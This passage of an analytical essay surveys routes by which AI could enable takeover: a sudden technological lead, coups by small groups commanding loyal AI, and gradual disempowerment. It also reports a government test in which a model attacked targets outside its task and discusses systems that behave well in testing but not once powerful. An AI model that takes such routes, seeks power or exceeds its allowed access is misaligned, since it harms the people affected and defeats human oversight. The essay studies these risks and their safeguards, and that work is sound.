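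The lead shrinks like this only if most progress is shared. If every project kept all its discoveries secret, the leader would stay the same number of years ahead. Kokotajlo still thought that a company doing 30 per cent of the strategically important research at the start of such a period could probably gain a decisive advantage. A reader suggested that spying and leaks might not speed up as much as research, which would help the leader keep its secrets. Kokotajlo agreed that this would matter but did not know whether it would be enough.

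The best objection to the sudden-lead route is that other projects will always be only slightly behind and can join forces against the leader. Kokotajlo had set out to answer this objection, which is strong if the rivals really do unite. Members of the reading group discussed how a few hundred Spanish soldiers had conquered the Aztec and Inca empires. Some pointed out that disease had weakened the empires and that many local people had joined the Spanish. Kokotajlo answered that an AI system could find human allies too. A fairly small technological lead can therefore be enough to gain control of a divided society.

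### A small group that commands AI systems

*AI-enabled coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, describes a different route to control. Anyone who seizes power has so far needed the help of many people, such as soldiers, officials and engineers, who can stop a coup if enough of them refuse. A small group would need far less human help if AI systems did that work and obeyed only the group.

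Davidson and his co-authors consider three ways an advantage in AI could lead to control over a society. A head of state could openly order that military and government AI systems be loyal to him personally. A developer could secretly build in a loyalty that becomes apparent only later. Or a few people could keep the most capable systems to themselves and use them to plan a takeover, develop weapons or attack computer networks. Whoever took power could then replace the people who still refused to obey.

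Unlike Bostrom's route, this one doesn't require an AI system that outperforms the rest of the world. A president who already commands an army might need only systems good enough to replace disobedient officers. The argument depends most on whether AI can do the work of the people whose refusal would stop the coup. An AI system that writes excellent battle plans would not be enough while people still drive the tanks, guard the prisons and run the power stations, because those people could refuse.

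One reader of "AI-enabled coups" pointed out that the plotters would have to trust the AI systems to seize power for them, and could not easily use people to keep the systems in check. If the systems had goals of their own, they could take power for themselves. This risk might deter a cautious leader, though rulers have often taken a similar one with their own bodyguards. Everyone else would lose control whether the plotters or the AI systems took power.

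A society can make such a coup harder before anyone tries it. Davidson and his co-authors recommend that developers train AI systems to refuse to help with coups and check them for hidden loyalties, and that more than one institution have access to the most capable systems. These safeguards would be most useful if governments adopted them before AI did much of an army's work, because a leader who already had obedient systems could ignore the rules.

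### A gradual transfer of decisions

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, describe a route with no sudden lead and no plot:

1. Economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these systems need people's work.
2. AI becomes a cheaper or better substitute for that work.
3. Organisations hand tasks and decisions to AI, and those that refuse lose out to those that don't.
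4. As people earn less and matter less to production, organisations have less reason to serve them.
5. Losses in one area cause losses in others, for instance when firms that profit from AI use the money to lobby governments.
6. People can no longer direct resources or change the course of events, even though each AI system does what its operator asked.

This route could end with nobody in control. People would have lost the ability to decide outcomes, but no person or machine would necessarily have planned this or gained that ability.

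The economy now depends on people as workers and consumers. According to Kulveit and colleagues, about 60 per cent of US output goes to pay for labour, and consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of output. If AI did most of the work, wages would fall as a share of the economy, and people would increasingly need income from investments or the state.

The closest historical comparison is with rentier states, which live mainly on oil revenue and similar income rather than taxes on their citizens. Their governments tend to depend less on public support because they can pay off the army and the elite. A government that lived on taxes from AI companies might behave similarly. It might also need fewer human soldiers and police, who can refuse to fire on a crowd.

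The comparison is worrying but does not prove that democracy would fail. Norway was already a democracy when it found oil, and it has remained one. Pensioners also have a lot of political influence in many countries, even though most of them no longer work. Laws and habits can keep a government answerable to people it does not need economically, though nobody knows whether they would still do so if it needed almost nobody economically.

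Kulveit and colleagues argue that using one part of society to correct another would only move the problem. If the state taxed AI profits and paid everyone an income, for example, people could still buy what they need, but they would depend on a state that no longer depended on them.

The argument depends most on the assumption that people will not take decisions back from AI in time. Jedlička (2026) disputes this in *Why do we need social singularity?*, arguing that the account includes feedback that worsens the loss of influence but omits feedback that would slow it, such as political opposition and conflict. People also act on their expectations of AI, as depositors act on theirs in a bank run, so the largest disruption might come before the most advanced systems. Jedlička calls such a break in society's development a "social singularity".

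Jedlička argues persuasively that the decline would not be smooth, but he does not show that the opposition would win. He himself argues that conflict could send events in several directions. Frightened voters might ban AI from some jobs, while a frightened government might put AI in control of its army before a rival did the same. Opposition would also be strongest early on, because a drivers' strike can no longer stop a railway once its trains run without drivers.

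### What the three routes require

The routes share four broad conditions, but they need them to very different degrees.

| Condition | Sudden lead | Seizure by a small group | Gradual transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A large gap, even against rivals who use AI | Must be enough to beat a coalition | Must be enough to beat or replace domestic opponents | AI need only beat human workers on cost or quality |
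| Exclusive and lasting possession | Essential | Needed at least until the group is secure | Not needed, since everyone can use the same AI |
| Access to money, systems or authority | The leader gains it through its lead | The group often has some already | Organisations hand it over |
| Failure of countermeasures | Rivals fail to catch up or unite | Courts, officials and soldiers fail to stop the group | Voters and regulators fail to take decisions back |

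Evidence that AI companies are closely matched counts strongly against a sudden lead but hardly at all against a gradual transfer of control. Close competition may speed up the transfer, because every firm can buy a good AI system and fears that its rivals will use one first.

### How long leads last

Leads among public AI models are short-lived. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra shared first place on a general index of AI performance from the testing company Artificial Analysis on 7 September 2026. By 29 September, Claude Opus 5.5 had overtaken both.

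Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that the best models anyone could download for free trailed the best models overall by about three months on average. In January 2026, it estimated that the average gap between the best American and Chinese models was about seven months.

Three months is slightly less than the shortest lead in Kokotajlo's original argument, and seven months is within his range. But he was describing a world where technology advances 10 to 100 times faster than in the industrial era. By his reasoning, a seven-month lead would be far too short at anything like today's pace.

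These estimates have two weaknesses as a measure of strategic advantage. They cover only models that outsiders can test, so they miss any lead that a company keeps secret. They also leave out the number of chips each organisation has to run its models on, and two organisations with equally good models can be very unequal if one has a hundred times as many chips. That gap is slow to close because a large data centre takes years to build, even if a rival can download the model itself in hours.

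The gap also varies by task. AI systems have shown a clear lead over trained people in text persuasion but not in forecasting, and rivals who use AI themselves could close much of the gap in either. These results are far from a lead over every other government and company at once.

### How much authority organisations give to AI

The use of AI agents is growing quickly. McKinsey's survey *The state of AI in 2026* found that 40 per cent of companies with revenue above a billion dollars were expanding their use of agents, up from 27 per cent a year earlier.

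A company counts the same in such a figure whether its agents sort emails or sign contracts. The survey therefore shows that many firms are able to hand over authority, but not how much they have handed over.

In September 2026 Anthropic published a more direct measure for its own work, saying that Claude "leads" 26 per cent of its AI research and development, up from less than 1 per cent in February. However, people still supervise this work, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. An AI company is also likely to delegate far more to AI than a hospital or a bank would.

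Kulveit and colleagues suggest better measures, including the share of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI systems and the amount of money those systems spend without supervision. It would also help to know how often people overrule the systems and how long a firm could operate without AI. A firm that could go back to human staff within a week has given up much less control than one that has dismissed everyone who knew how to do the job.

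### Access that nobody granted

An AI system could also gain access that no organisation gave it. The UK government's AI Security Institute tested an early version of GPT-6 Astra in simulated computer networks, with OpenAI's safeguards against cyberattacks switched off. According to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026), the model completed an unrequested attack on targets outside its task in 29.2 per cent of runs, compared with 6.3 per cent for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. In 2026, AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic also reached real organisations' systems without authorisation.

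The results are good evidence that a capable system can gain access beyond what its users intended, but weaker evidence about control, which would require keeping that access after the victims noticed. The owner of a hacked network can disconnect it, restore the data from backups and call the police. The test also doesn't show how often the public version would gain such access, because the institute had switched off the safeguards.

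Defenders have AI as well. Narayanan and Kapoor argue in an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute that AI often favours defenders, because they can search their own systems for flaws and fix them before an attack. Google, for instance, has used language models to find security problems in open-source software. Barak and Edelman also expect people with AI tools to be able to prove that far more of their important software is secure.

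This defence protects only organisations that make the repairs. A bank may fix a flaw the day it learns of it, but a small water company may take months, and an attacker can choose to target the water company.

### Capability and power

Narayanan and Kapoor think people debating AI give too little attention to the difference between a system's capability (what it can do) and its power (how far it can change the world). They describe the feared loss of control as two steps, in which greater capability first gives AI systems power and that power then lets them escape human control.

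Many people who worry about superintelligence doubt that anyone can prevent greater capability from turning into dangerous power, so they try to make sure that powerful systems will have good goals. Narayanan and Kapoor think this can be prevented, and they want to prevent it.

One method is the security principle of "least privilege", which means giving each system only the access its task needs. Software that plans a firm's deliveries doesn't need permission to withdraw the firm's money, however capable it is. Organisations can also require AI systems to perform well on minor tasks before trusting them with important ones. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a system that took its instructions absurdly literally would fail long before anyone put it in charge of anything important.

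Their own medical example shows both the value and the limits of this. The health software company Epic sold a system for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. It seemed accurate in the company's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One reason was that it had learned to use whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics. Experience exposed the fault, but only after hospitals had started using the system on patients.

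A harder case is a system that behaves well during testing and badly once it has power. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay calls such deception an engineering problem, and points out that developers can examine the inside of a model and use other AI systems to look for signs of it. These checks are a reason for hope, but nobody has shown that they would catch a system much more capable than today's.

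In their later guide, Narayanan and Kapoor add that an AI system could not remove these limits by improving itself, because many of them lie outside the system. A better design does not give it a banking licence or command of an army, so self-improvement alone would not bring control. But a more capable system might be better at persuading an official to give it access, or at breaking in, so capability and access are not fully separate.

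### What limits the returns to intelligence

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, is much more optimistic than Narayanan and Kapoor about how quickly AI could change the world, yet he also thinks that intelligence is often not what holds things up. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), an essay mainly about the benefits of AI, he lists five other limits:

- **The speed of the outside world:** cells, animals and machines take time to respond, so many experiments cannot run faster.
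- **Missing data:** more thinking cannot replace measurements that nobody has made.
- **Complexity:** some systems are so chaotic that even a very powerful AI could predict them only slightly further ahead than people can.
- **Constraints from people:** laws, habits and public opposition can stop a technology that works.
- **Physical laws:** nothing travels faster than light, for example.

These limits would also slow anyone who tried to use AI to gain control. Before trying a new secret police, a planner would lack data on how the population would respond to it, and the planner's opponents could use the delay to organise.

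Amodei expects AI to find ways around many of these limits over time, for instance by designing faster experiments, though not around the laws of physics. His list is therefore a good reason to doubt that a brilliant system could take over in days, but a weaker reason to doubt that it could gain influence over decades. The limits that come from people differ from the rest because people can choose to remove them.

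### Whether competition forces organisations to delegate

Kulveit and colleagues think competition will leave organisations little choice but to remove those constraints. They expect AI systems to eventually make faster and better decisions about investment and supplies, so firms that insist on close human supervision will fall behind. Governments will feel the same pressure from rival states. The pressure can also grow because people who think AI will soon do a job have less reason to learn it, which leaves fewer people able to do it.

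The strength of this pressure depends on how much firms gain by delegating. Suppose firms run largely by AI have 10 per cent of a market. If their sales grow 5 per cent a year faster than their competitors', they will reach half the market in about 45 years. If their sales grow 20 per cent a year faster, they will reach it in about 12. Forty-five years is plenty of time to pass new laws, but 12 may not be.

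Mistakes could also cancel the gain from growing 5 per cent faster, for example if AI errors bankrupted one in 20 of the AI-run firms every year. Narayanan and Kapoor expect roughly this to happen to firms that give up too much control.

Narayanan and Kapoor's argument works only where a firm bears the consequences of its own mistakes. They acknowledge that clothing factories, meatpackers and steamboat companies once competed by cutting back on safety, because most of the harm fell on workers and customers. Regulation ended this by making the companies bear the consequences. They give social media as an example of where regulation has failed. Its harms are hard to trace to a particular product, researchers still disagree about them, and regulators have been slow to act.

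If citizens slowly lost their say because thousands of firms and government offices had each handed a few decisions to AI, there would be no single accident to investigate and no obvious company to fine. In this respect, a gradual loss of human influence would probably be more like the harms of social media than a steamboat boiler explosion, which can be traced to the boiler's owner.

Narayanan and Kapoor are also less worried about races between countries. They compare AI with nuclear power, which never produced a race like the one for nuclear weapons and whose accidents mostly harm the country that was careless. The comparison is reasonable for hospitals and power grids, but their essay leaves out military AI, where a government may fear losing a war more than an accident. Handing military authority to AI would also remove the soldiers who could refuse to take part in a coup.
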